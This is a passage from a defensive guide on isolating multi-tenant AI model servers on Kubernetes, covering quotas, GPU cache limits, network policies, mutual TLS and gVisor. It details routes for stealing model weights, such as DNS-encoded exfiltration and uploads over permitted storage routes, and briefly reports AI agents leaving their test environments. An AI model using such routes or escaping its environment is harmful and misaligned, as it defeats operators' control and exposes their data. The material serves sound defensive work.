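Some Kubernetes objects don't belong to any namespace, including storage classes, admission webhooks and custom resource definitions, which add new kinds of object to the API. Two teams that need different versions of the same definition can't both have them in one cluster. Persistent volumes are also cluster-wide and can outlast the pods that used them. Where tenants share a storage class, the Kubernetes documentation recommends deleting released volumes so that another namespace can't reuse them, which matters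 if the volumes hold model weights.

By default, a pod can look up the services of every namespace through the cluster's DNS. It can also connect to every other pod until someone adds a network policy, and these connections are unencrypted by default. If the cluster's network plugin doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect.

An operator can close some of these gaps by dedicating nodes to a tenant. A taint on a node keeps out pods that lack a matching toleration, and a node selector keeps the tenant's pods from running elsewhere. Both are necessary, and an admission webhook can add the toleration and node selector to every pod in the tenant's namespace. The platform team should also reject tolerations a tenant isn't entitled to, since anyone who writes a pod manifest can add one.

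An attacker who escapes from a container on a dedicated node finds only that tenant's containers and volumes. The Kubernetes developers call the risk of disclosure only "slightly lower", because a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet or of other pods on the node to reach the rest of the cluster. Dedicated nodes also waste less with model servers than with small web applications, since a model server that holds all of a node's GPUs already takes up most of the node's valuable capacity.

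A virtual cluster gives each tenant its own API server, controllers and database, while the pods still run on the underlying cluster's nodes. Tenants can install their own custom resource definitions, and one tenant's flood of API requests or misconfigured policy doesn't affect the others, but the nodes are as exposed as before. vCluster, which sells virtual clusters, offers shared nodes for development and trusted teams but makes private nodes the default for untrusted or production GPU tenants, which suggests that a separate control plane doesn't isolate those tenants well enough without separate machines.

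If each tenant has its own cluster, the tenants share no Kubernetes components. But the company has to run and patch more control planes, and it can't easily use an idle GPU in one cluster for work in another.

| Arrangement | Own nodes and kernels | Own cluster-wide objects | Own API server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | No | No | No |
| Namespace with dedicated nodes | Yes | No | No |
| Virtual cluster on shared nodes | No | Yes | Yes |
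| Separate cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Limits on processor, memory and disk

A namespace shares its nodes' capacity with other namespaces, and without limits one pod can take most of it. An operator can give each container a request, which Kubernetes uses to choose a node, and a limit, which the container must not exceed. The scheduler adds up the requests on a node and won't place a pod that doesn't fit, even if the node is nearly idle. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, if a container has a limit but no request, Kubernetes normally uses the limit as the request too.

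A container that reaches its processor limit slows down. The kernel usually counts processor time in periods of 100 milliseconds. With a limit of four processors, a container gets 400 milliseconds of processor time per period. If 16 threads are busy, they use that up in 25 milliseconds and then wait for the remaining 75. In a model server, the processor prepares work for the GPU, so an expensive GPU sits idle during the wait. It therefore makes sense to give the server a generous processor limit. Its processor request also matters, because it sets the container's share of processor time when several containers compete.

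Reaching the memory limit is more disruptive. As a container approaches it, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached file data. If it can't free enough, it kills processes. The Kubernetes documentation says the kernel typically stops one process in the container, but CloudBolt's *So You Want to Be a Wizard* explains that recent versions of Kubernetes configure the kernel to kill them all. Killing them all is better for a server with several processes, because a server that has lost only some of them may keep its port open without answering. Kubernetes then restarts the container, which has to load its 16 GB of weights again.

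When a node runs short of memory, Kubernetes can also evict a pod whose containers haven't reached their limits. Pods using more memory than they requested are likely to be evicted. Kubernetes prefers to evict pods with no processor or memory settings, according to its *Pod Quality of Service Classes*. Setting the server's requests equal to its limits gives it the best protection. Kubernetes 1.37 also turned on by default a beta feature that lets operators have the kernel reserve the memory that pods request.

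Memory-backed volumes, including the one at `/dev/shm` in the example, count towards the memory limit. Each can grow until it reaches its own size limit or the pod's memory limit. If the operator has set neither, it can use up all the memory on the node.

Temporary storage includes the container's writable files, its logs and its disk-backed temporary volumes. Kubernetes evicts a pod that exceeds its storage limit. In the example, the volumes for weights and caches can hold a total of 25 GiB, so a limit of 30 GiB leaves some space for logs. Eviction deletes those volumes, so the replacement pod has to download the weights again. The process limit is a kubelet setting, not a pod setting. It stops a runaway program from using up the node's process IDs, but threads also count towards it, so a low limit can break a model server.

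These settings can drift like any others, and a namespace has two objects to hold them in place. A ResourceQuota caps the total for the namespace. A LimitRange gives defaults to containers that specify nothing, and sets a maximum for each container. Once a quota covers processor or memory, Kubernetes rejects pods that don't state the corresponding values, so the defaults save a lot of failed deployments. For the example, the namespace could look like this:

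```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: assistant
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata: {name: totals, namespace: assistant}
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "2"
    requests.cpu: "16"
    requests.memory: 64Gi
    limits.memory: 64Gi
    requests.nvidia.com/gpu: "2"
---
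apiVersion: v1
kind: LimitRange
metadata: {name: per-container, namespace: assistant}
spec:
  limits:
  - type: Container
    defaultRequest: {cpu: 500m}
    default: {memory: 2Gi}
    max: {memory: 32Gi}
```

The quota allows two GPUs, although the server uses one, because Kubernetes normally starts the new pod before it stops the old one during an update. With a quota of one GPU, the new pod could never start. Quotas don't cover everything that pods share. The Kubernetes documentation gives network traffic as an example, and describes the plugin for limiting bandwidth as experimental.

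### How Kubernetes counts GPUs

Traditionally, a program called a device plugin reports to Kubernetes how many GPUs a node has, and a pod requests a whole number of them. The request must equal the limit. A plugin can offer slices of a GPU as separate items, but Malleni, Sevilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* that, under this model, an administrator must set up these slices in advance. When they used a tool that creates slices on demand, transcription jobs finished 36% sooner on average.

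Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), stable since Kubernetes 1.35, lets pods request devices by description instead of by count. A driver publishes the devices on each node along with their attributes. An administrator groups them into device classes, and a pod submits a claim, such as one for a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory. Several pods can share a device by referring to the same claim. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management*, DRA doesn't support preemption, so an urgent pod has to wait for a GPU even if a less important pod is using it.

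NVIDIA's DRA driver can share a GPU between pods or divide it into slices with MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning feature. NVIDIA donated the driver to CNCF in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands*. DRA drivers can also serve old-style requests for a number of GPUs, a feature that became stable in version 1.37, so the example's manifest wouldn't have to change. An operator who switches to claims should check that the namespace's quota also counts them.

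### Why none of this caps work inside the GPU

Counts and claims determine which pod gets a GPU, but they don't limit what the pod does with it. The memory limit doesn't help either, because it applies only to the node's main memory, and the GPU driver manages GPU memory separately. A container with a 32 GiB memory limit can fill all 80 GB on the example's GPU. That is harmless if one tenant has the whole GPU. But when many users share one model server, Kubernetes can show that the pod is busy but not whose requests are responsible.

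The scarce resource inside the GPU is usually the key-value cache. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens refer back to. Suppose the example's model has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores its cache at 16-bit precision. Each token then needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

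where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the two bytes in each number. A request of 32,768 tokens, counting the prompt and the answer together, takes about 4.3 GB. The 64 GB beside the weights has room for at most 14 such requests.

| Tokens per request | Cache per request | Requests that fit in 64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.13 GB | 476 |
| 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 59 |
| 32,768 | 4.29 GB | 14 |
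| 131,072 | 17.18 GB | 3 |

The real numbers are lower because vLLM's default memory budget is only 90% of the GPU's memory. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) kept this default in their tests at the University of Bristol, described in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*. In the example, that budget leaves 56 GB for the cache and all other working memory. Thirteen long requests would take 55.8 GB of it, so 12 is a more realistic maximum. Storing the cache at 8-bit precision would roughly double the capacity, and requests that begin with the same text can share part of their cache.

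When the cache is full, vLLM makes new requests wait and may interrupt running ones and recompute them later. One tenant with a dozen long documents can therefore stall everyone else without crashing anything or exceeding any Kubernetes limit. A cap on requests per minute doesn't prevent this, since one request of 32,768 tokens takes as much cache as 32 requests of 1,024 tokens each.

The operator has to set these limits in the model server and the gateway. Multiplying the maximum context length by the maximum number of concurrent requests gives the worst case for memory. On a much larger deployment, Watson and colleagues capped ongoing requests at 128 to limit queueing. With that cap, the example's GPU would have room for only about 3,300 tokens per request if all 128 were running, so the company would need a lower cap or shorter contexts.

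Limits for each tenant belong in the gateway, which can identify the caller. With four tenants and room for 12 long requests, it could allow each tenant three at a time. It should also limit each tenant's tokens per minute to cap its use of computing time. The limit on concurrency doesn't do this, because a tenant can send short requests one after another all day. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the gateway can set aside the maximum number of tokens the request allows and return the unused ones afterwards. Google Cloud recommends that companies serving several customers from one cluster set rate limits for each tenant and alerts for unusual token use per session.

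### A supercomputer and a coding cluster

The Bristol service runs on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research, and is not yet in production. The team took a group of nodes out of the ordinary job queue and installed Kubernetes on them to analyse sensitive data, such as medical records, and to host models for researchers, including users from the UK AI Security Institute. The service applies permissions and network policies to namespaces, much as in the example.

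The network policies missed the fastest traffic. Supercomputers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without going through the kernel's network code. Kubernetes enforces its policies on ordinary network traffic, so they have little effect on RDMA. Watson and colleagues adopted an earlier design that gives each workload a numbered virtual network. The switches deliver data only within the same virtual network, and the card's driver checks which Linux network namespace a request comes from. A container can't change its namespace.

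In a preliminary attack test, the team used a third container to try to listen in on traffic between two others. They gave it the identifiers of one of the two, but it still couldn't open a connection. The separation added no meaningful delay compared with Kubernetes alone, although Kubernetes itself raised the delay for small messages from about 2.2 to 3.1 microseconds.

Each workload needs an annotation in its manifest to get its own virtual network, and the annotation is easy to forget. For the model-hosting service, an admission policy adds the annotation whenever it is missing.

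The namespace for data-analysis jobs is the weak point. Its pods need network libraries from the host, and Baseline forbids mounting host directories, so the team set the whole namespace to Privileged. Watson and colleagues say this leaves "a broad attack surface" and undermines the cluster's isolation. They suggest finer admission policies as one remedy. A policy that matched Restricted except for read-only access to the necessary library directories would be a big improvement.

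The team also ran out of resources that a quota on processors, memory and GPUs doesn't cover. Finished jobs kept their virtual network numbers until someone deleted the jobs, so the team made jobs expire automatically. The network cards impose a harder limit, because each isolated pod needs one of a card's hardware pools and only three are available to users.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a more ordinary arrangement at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. A cluster serves a coding model to developers from several departments, whose source code and database designs end up in the same GPU memory and logs. The company divides some of its GPUs with MIG and uses separate namespaces with strict network policies, encrypted connections that authenticate both ends, and an access token for each developer.

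These layers don't separate developers inside the model server they share. MIG doesn't apply to the large model, because it is spread across several whole GPUs. The server also reuses cached prompt text between requests, and 86.4% of prompt tokens came from that cache during the study's four weeks of use. Peng and colleagues rely on the hardware, network and access controls to keep tenants apart, but a permitted request has already passed all of these by the time it reaches the cache. Their study is about cost, and it covers isolation in one paragraph without reporting a test of it. Giving each department its own secret value, which vLLM supports, would stop departments from sharing cache entries, while developers within a department could still reuse one another's.

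The personal tokens may be the most useful layer here, because they let a gateway limit each person's use. Coding agents resend large amounts of source code at every step, and the study's figures imply about 73,000 prompt tokens per request. On the example's GPU, a prompt of that length would take 9.6 GB of cache, so the cache could hold only five such prompts if they had no text in common.

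## The case for limiting connections first

Container settings and namespace rules make it harder for an attacker to break out of a model server, but attackers often don't need to. An open port, a monitoring page on the public internet or a key that reads every customer's data can give them prompts, weights or control of a machine while the container stays intact. Even the SGLang flaws that required no credentials were useful only to an attacker who could reach the service. An operator should therefore decide what can reach the server, and what the server can reach with its credentials, before choosing between a container and a virtual machine. Those limits are useful with either, and with serverless functions.

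### Services open to anyone

GPU servers often run a small monitoring program, such as NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors over HTTP, typically on port 9400. Between March and May 2026, researchers at the security company Lava ran four internet scans for exporters that anyone could reach. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, they found more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and none of the servers required authentication.

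About a quarter of them also exposed the exporter's profiling pages, which developers use to find out why a program is slow. A flaw in these pages, CVE-2026-47483, let outsiders crash the exporter without logging in. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs, and the extra load could slow down a model on the same machine. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) says it might also disclose information. Version 4.8.2 fixes it. Lava's researchers first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's own unmodified container.

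A firewall rule that let only the monitoring system connect to port 9400 would have kept outsiders away from the exporter, even before anyone knew about the flaw. Stronger isolation would not have done this, because the flaw didn't involve crossing a container or virtual machine boundary. Customers can't assume their provider has written such a firewall rule. At Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider, customers had deployed all the exposed DCGM exporters themselves.

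Lava also scanned for baseboard management controllers, small computers inside servers that can restart the machine, open a remote console and replace its firmware. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 36,872 controllers were reachable from the public internet and 24,650 gave out password-derived data before login. These controllers run below the operating system, so an attacker who takes one over is also below any container or hypervisor on the machine.

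Both scans counted exposed machines but did not measure how many were broken into or how much harm followed. Help Net Security mentions signs of an intruder on just one of the controllers.

### Customers exposed to each other

Tests inside AI clouds give a better idea of what an attacker could do. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026. One provider ran virtual clusters on shared nodes, against the advice of vCluster, whose software it used. Its default-deny network policies didn't work properly, and anyone on the internet could reach the kubelet on every node. The cluster's software was also more than two years out of date.

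The testers found three possible ways to obtain another customer's credentials and run code in its workloads. They built one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account they owned. Another customer on the same infrastructure sold access to open models, so an attacker could have read its users' prompts. An attacker might also have changed the answers, which is dangerous if a coding agent runs the commands it receives. The provider eventually fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

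In another case, a provider gave each customer a dashboard of that customer's metrics, but the credential the dashboard used could read every customer's metrics and logs. Nanos and colleagues could see request counts from other customers' vLLM servers, along with data from banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

The dashboard case is clearer evidence for limiting connections first, because reading everyone's data required only a key that the provider had handed out. The virtual cluster case doesn't prove that network limits matter most, because shared nodes and old software also contributed, and the testers don't say how much. The testers also escaped from containers at several providers.

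### How a network policy works

The basic tool for limiting connections in Kubernetes is the NetworkPolicy, an object that belongs to a namespace. It selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may have. By default, all connections to and from a pod are allowed. Once a policy selects the pod for ingress (incoming connections), the pod accepts only those on the list. Egress (outgoing connections) is restricted in the same way but separately, so a pod can have strict rules in one direction and none in the other.

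According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the rules are additive. If one policy admits the gateway and another admits the metrics collector, both can connect, whichever policy came first. There are no deny rules, so a policy that allows everything overrides any stricter ones for the pods it selects.

Two pods can connect only if the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules both allow it. Replies are then allowed automatically, so the model server can answer the gateway without permission to open connections of its own.

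Standard rules can match pod labels, namespace labels, IP address ranges and ports, but not domain names, URLs or certificates. Enforcement depends on the cluster's network plugin, so the company should test its policies by attempting a connection they forbid.

### The policy for the example

The first policy selects every pod in the assistant's namespace, including any added later, and allows no traffic in either direction.

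```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: deny-all, namespace: assistant}
spec:
  podSelector: {}                        # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

Two more policies allow connections from the gateway and the metrics collector, which run in their own namespaces. Kubernetes labels each namespace with its name, and nobody can change that label, so the policies can safely match on it.

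```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: admit-gateway, namespace: assistant}
spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: model-server}}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector: {matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}}
      podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: gateway}}
    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 8000}]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
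kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: admit-metrics, namespace: assistant}
spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: model-server}}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector: {matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: monitoring}}
      podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: metrics-collector}}
    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 8000}]
```

In the gateway rule, `podSelector` has no hyphen of its own, so a calling pod must both be in the gateway namespace and have the gateway label. If it had one, the rule would admit every pod in the gateway namespace, plus any pod in the assistant's own namespace with the gateway label.

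The last policy lets the pod look up DNS names and fetch its weights. Suppose the company uses Google Cloud, which offers a private route to its storage through a fixed range of four addresses that it doesn't announce to the internet. The company's DNS has to point the storage service's name to that range.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: fetch-weights, namespace: assistant}
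spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: model-server}}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:                                  # the cluster's DNS server
    - namespaceSelector: {matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}}
      podSelector: {matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}}
    ports: [{protocol: UDP, port: 53}, {protocol: TCP, port: 53}]
  - to:                                  # private route to storage
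    - ipBlock: {cidr: 199.36.153.4/30}
    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 443}]
  - to:                                  # short-lived storage credentials
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 169.254.169.254/32}
    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 80}]
```

The third egress rule applies only to GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, where pods get their storage credentials from a metadata server on the node. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GKE authentication issues* gives the rule's address for clusters with Google's newer network plugin, and a different address and port for other clusters.

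The policies block the internet, the company's databases and other teams' pods. They also block access to the extra port that vLLM's PyTorch component may open on every network interface. The node's health checks still work, because Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and its own node.

### Gaps in the policy

That exception for the node also allows connections from the model server to the node, so an intruder in the server can connect to the kubelet or to a monitoring program there. Those services therefore need their own authentication.

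Pods that use the host's network are another gap. Most network plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's, so they ignore the pods when matching labels. If DCGM Exporter runs this way, a policy that selects it probably has no effect, and the operator needs a firewall rule for the node instead. A metrics collector on the host's network also wouldn't match the rule above.

Policies also don't cover specialised networks that bypass the kernel, as the Bristol team found with RDMA. On one provider's InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting GPU servers, Nanos and colleagues could list 532 host names and endpoints, including other customers' machines. The provider had created a separate partition for its customer but left the default one active.

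A new policy can take a while to reach the plugin, and a pod that starts in the meantime may run unprotected. Putting the policies in the namespace template avoids this by having them in place before the first pod starts. Changing a policy may also leave existing connections open, depending on the plugin, so in an emergency, deleting the pod cuts off a model more reliably than editing its policy.

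Finally, anyone with permission to create policies in the namespace can add one that allows everything. A newer object, ClusterNetworkPolicy, lets administrators set cluster-wide rules that override those in a namespace. In June 2026, Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, described it as an alpha version with a beta planned for around November. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, reports that Google added it to GKE as a preview that August. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced it for new clusters on AWS's managed Kubernetes service. Where it isn't available, the platform team can use Kubernetes permissions to prevent other engineers from creating policies.

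### How data leaves through permitted connections

The example's policy permits DNS lookups, which an intruder can use to send out data. They can encode part of a file in a long name under a domain they control. The cluster's DNS server can't resolve the name itself, so it forwards the query, which ends up at the intruder's own DNS server. A name has at most 253 characters, enough for roughly 140 bytes of data. A stolen API key fits in a single lookup, while sending 16 GB takes about 114 million lookups, or 32 hours at 1,000 lookups per second.

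Rules based on domain names don't solve this problem. On GKE, the operator can list permitted names, and the plugin allows traffic to the addresses the cluster's DNS returns for them. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* explains that pods can still look up any name. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, a proposal to add such rules to ClusterNetworkPolicy, also excludes DNS filtering. It permits domain names only in allow rules, because a plugin may not know every address behind a name and an incomplete deny rule would let forbidden traffic through. With an allow rule, the worst result is a failed connection.

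Doing without DNS is safer. The private storage range is fixed, so the company can write the storage service's name and address into the pod's hosts file and delete the DNS rule. Workloads that need more names can use a DNS server that resolves only approved names.

The permitted route to storage is harder to close, because it also leads to other people's storage. Google's services share a range of addresses, and a rule based on addresses and ports can't distinguish between them. An intruder in the model server could use a credential for their own storage account to upload the weights there, over the route the company opened for downloads. Domain-name rules have the same weakness, and in Google Cloud's example, allowing traffic to the name of one Google service also allows traffic to the others.

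### Proxies, private endpoints and perimeters

An egress proxy can be more selective. The operator blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy, which makes permitted connections on the pod's behalf. A simple proxy checks the host name. One that decrypts the traffic can also check the full URL, so it could allow downloads from one storage path and refuse all uploads. A proxy can also keep logs, which standard network policies don't. But the operator has to maintain the proxy and route traffic through it, and according to Kubernetes' proposal, inspecting traffic this closely can add delay. A proxy that decrypts traffic also has access to every credential passing through it, so it needs careful isolation of its own.

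Cloud providers can make a similar check at the storage service. On AWS, a company can connect its network to storage through a private endpoint, which avoids the public internet, and attach a policy to that endpoint. AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* gives a sample policy that requires the caller and the storage to belong to the same organisation. This blocks an intruder who uses an outside credential or tries to copy weights to an outside account. AWS calls this kind of policy a guardrail because it limits what callers can do without granting them any permissions.

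Google lets an organisation put a service perimeter around its cloud resources. By default, the perimeter blocks copies to storage outside it. It also refuses requests from unauthorised networks, so a thief can't use a stolen storage credential from home. These restrictions apply even if someone accidentally makes the weights publicly readable.

According to Google Cloud's overview of the product, the perimeter covers only Google's managed services. It doesn't block other companies' services on the internet or fully control metadata, such as the names of storage buckets. Google Cloud therefore overstates the protection when it says, in its best practices for AI workloads, that attackers can't take data outside the perimeter even with compromised credentials. A deployment needs egress rules to close the ordinary route to the internet and the perimeter to keep the storage route from leading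 to outside accounts.

### Separate identities for download and serving

Limiting connections also means limiting what credentials allow. Workload identity replaces a stored key with short-lived credentials that the cloud provider issues to each workload. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a metadata server on every node that intercepts pods' requests for credentials and gives each pod one for its own service account. A storage service then checks what that account may do.

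Without workload identity, a pod that contacts the cloud's instance metadata service may receive the node's credentials, which often allow much more than one workload needs, such as downloading other teams' images. Operators who don't use workload identity should block pods from the metadata address, which a deny-all egress policy does automatically.

In the example, the company would allow one service account to read files under a single path, such as `models/assistant/`. The account doesn't need permission to list the files, because the signed list of hashes already gives their names. Google Cloud also recommends logging all access to weights. Short-lived credentials offer limited protection, because at 1 Gbit/s a thief with a one-hour credential could download the 16 GB of weights 28 times.

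Operators shouldn't assume that GKE has workload identity enabled or policies that deny traffic in place, because setting up both is on Google's own checklist. *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) nevertheless states that GKE enforces least privilege by default.

With workload identity, the init container in the hardened manifest no longer serves its purpose of keeping the storage credential away from the model server. All containers in a pod share a service account, and Google's metadata server will give the credential to any of them. Network policies also apply to the whole pod, so the model server keeps the init container's route to storage after the download finishes.

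The company can solve both problems by downloading the weights in a separate pod. A Kubernetes Job, which runs a task to completion, gets the storage permission and the label `app: weight-download`. It fetches the files, checks their signature and writes them to a persistent volume. The model server mounts that volume read-only and runs under a separate service account without storage permission. In the `fetch-weights` policy, the company changes the selected label from `model-server` to `weight-download`. The server then has no egress, not even for DNS lookups.

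Each new release should get a fresh volume, so that a download never changes files a running server is using. Two servers on the same node still need separate volumes because of flaws like Copy Fail.

A server without egress may need a few changes. vLLM sends usage statistics by default, and its libraries may check online for model files, so the operator should turn off the statistics and set the libraries to offline mode. If users can submit image links, another program has to fetch the images and pass them to the server. The assistant's tools for looking up customers and sending email should also run in a separate pod with its own identity and connections.

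After disclosures in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments, OpenAI banned live internet access during frontier model training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Mutual TLS

Network policies identify pods by their labels, so anyone who can create a pod in the gateway's namespace can give it the gateway's label and connect to the model server. The policies also can't allow metrics requests while blocking prompts, because vLLM serves both on the same port. In the example, an intruder in the metrics collector could therefore send prompts to the model.

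Mutual TLS deals with both problems. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller must do so too. A small proxy in the model server's pod can check each caller's certificate, accept prompts only from the gateway and serve metrics only to the collector. vLLM then listens only inside the pod, and the network policies admit traffic only to the proxy's port. Many operators use a service mesh, which adds these proxies to pods and issues their certificates automatically.

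The proxy also blocks other programs on the node that the exception would let through, since they don't have a suitable certificate. The node's health checks don't have one either, so the operator needs to exempt the URL they use. Certificates usually belong to service accounts, so the gateway should have an account that no other pod in its namespace can use.

Mutual TLS doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the gateway, because a compromised gateway still has a valid certificate. The attacker could send prompts, read answers and try to exploit the model server through permitted URLs. LiteLLM's record of flaws makes this a realistic danger, so the gateway's egress and credentials should be limited at least as strictly as the model server's.

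### How long the weights take to leave

If an outgoing connection has to stay open, the operator can limit its speed. Sending the 16 GB of weights (128 gigabits) takes 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, but about 36 hours at 1 Mbit/s.

An attacker may not need the full files. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the model to about 4 GB and cuts the transfer time to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

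| Speed of outgoing connection | Full weights, 16 GB | 4-bit copy, 4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 128 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3.6 hours | 53 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 36 hours | 9 hours |

A cap is only useful if someone notices the transfer. Suppose an alarm goes off when the server has sent 1 GB more than usual. At 1 Gbit/s, the alarm goes off after eight seconds and leaves two minutes to stop the rest. At 1 Mbit/s, it goes off after a little over two hours and leaves 33 hours, enough time for an engineer to investigate even if the alarm comes at night. The company needs traffic logs from its network plugin or cloud provider to set up the alarm.

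Normal use determines how low the cap can go. If the example's server produces 2,000 tokens per second for all its users, at about four bytes each, the text itself needs only 64 kbit/s. But servers that stream answers often wrap every token in a message of perhaps 200 bytes, which raises the total to 3.2 Mbit/s. A 5 Mbit/s cap would leave room for that, and copying out the full weights would take about seven hours. Sending several tokens per message would allow a lower cap.

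Even a low bandwidth cap doesn't prevent theft. A patient attacker can send a little data each day and stay below the alarm threshold, or hide data in answers that pass through the gateway. Prompts and credentials are also much smaller than weights. At 1 Mbit/s, a one-megabyte file of customer records takes eight seconds to send.

### Who enforces the rules after an escape

Network plugins usually enforce policies in the node's kernel. An intruder can't change the rules from inside a properly confined container, but one who escapes and becomes root on the node can remove them. Limits on connections therefore can't replace a strong boundary around the workload.

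The policies above are still a sensible place to start. They take a few dozen lines and would have blocked or slowed many of the attacks on model servers described so far, whatever boundary surrounded the server. The company should also repeat the most important limits outside the node, where an attacker with root on the node can't remove them. Google Cloud recommends private nodes, which by default exchange no traffic with the public internet. Private nodes and a perimeter around the weight storage would together still restrict an attacker who had taken over the node's kernel.

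## The case for giving each workload its own kernel

Even in a hardened container or a locked-down namespace, a model server calls the node's kernel directly. Some engineers conclude that a shared kernel should never be the only barrier between parties who don't trust each other. They would give each workload its own kernel, so that an attacker who compromises that kernel still has to get through a second barrier with a smaller attack surface to reach the host.

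### Who holds this view

AWS follows this rule itself. In November 2025 it responded to three flaws in runc, the program that most container runtimes use to start containers. AWS states in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and doesn't use them to isolate customers from each other. The flaws therefore didn't put one customer at risk from another. AWS still had to update runc in many of its services, partly because customers use containers to separate their own workloads.

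The practice goes back to the first version of Lambda, AWS's serverless function service. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), AWS gave each customer separate virtual machines and used containers only to isolate the same customer's functions from each other. The team was dissatisfied even with that limited use of containers, because Lambda customers can run any Linux program. A strict filter on system calls would break some of those programs, while a loose one would expose more of the kernel. The paper cites a study in which a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224 system calls and 52 kinds of `ioctl` request.

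The security firm Wiz reached a similar position after finding a serious flaw in NVIDIA's software for running containers with GPUs. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* quotes Wiz's advice to "assume a vulnerability" and add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, especially where several tenants share a system. Moore (2026), in *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security*, describes containers as a way to control resource use, not a security boundary. She co-chairs CNCF's security group, but her employer, Edera, sells isolation software, and Wiz sells cloud security. AWS's position is more persuasive because AWS pays for the extra isolation in its own data centres and would save money if containers were enough.

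*Do containers still contain?* (2026), by the container security writer Rory McCune, goes furthest. It concludes that operators can't rely on a container for isolation at all if its image is untrusted or an attacker might run code inside it. In either case, they should assume that an attacker can reach the host. McCune still sees uses for containers, depending on the threats an operator faces and the risk it will accept.

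AWS applies its rule between customers, and Wiz emphasizes systems with several tenants, so neither clearly covers a company running its own model on its own node. McCune's conclusion does, because a flaw in almost any model server could let an attacker run code in the container.

### One system call in three designs

Suppose the example's model server reads part of a weight file with the system call `read`. In an ordinary container, the processor switches from the server's code to the host kernel. The kernel checks the call against the seccomp filter, looks for the data in the page cache, fetches it from disk if necessary and copies it into the server's memory.

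gVisor puts another kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, acts as a kernel for the container but runs in user space, where ordinary programs run without a kernel's privileges. The Sentry has its own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, filesystems and network stack. When the server calls `read`, gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel carries it out. The Sentry finds the file in its own tables and makes a separate `read` call to the host. A helper process called the Gofer normally opens the file for it. The server can't choose the arguments of the host call, which makes it much harder to exploit a flaw that depends on unusual ones.

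The Sentry handles many calls without involving the host. When the server requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of the sandbox's processes, which don't exist as separate processes on the host.

gVisor normally uses seccomp to intercept calls. The instruction still enters the host kernel briefly, but a seccomp rule stops it there and diverts it to the Sentry. gVisor can also intercept calls with the processor's virtualisation features.

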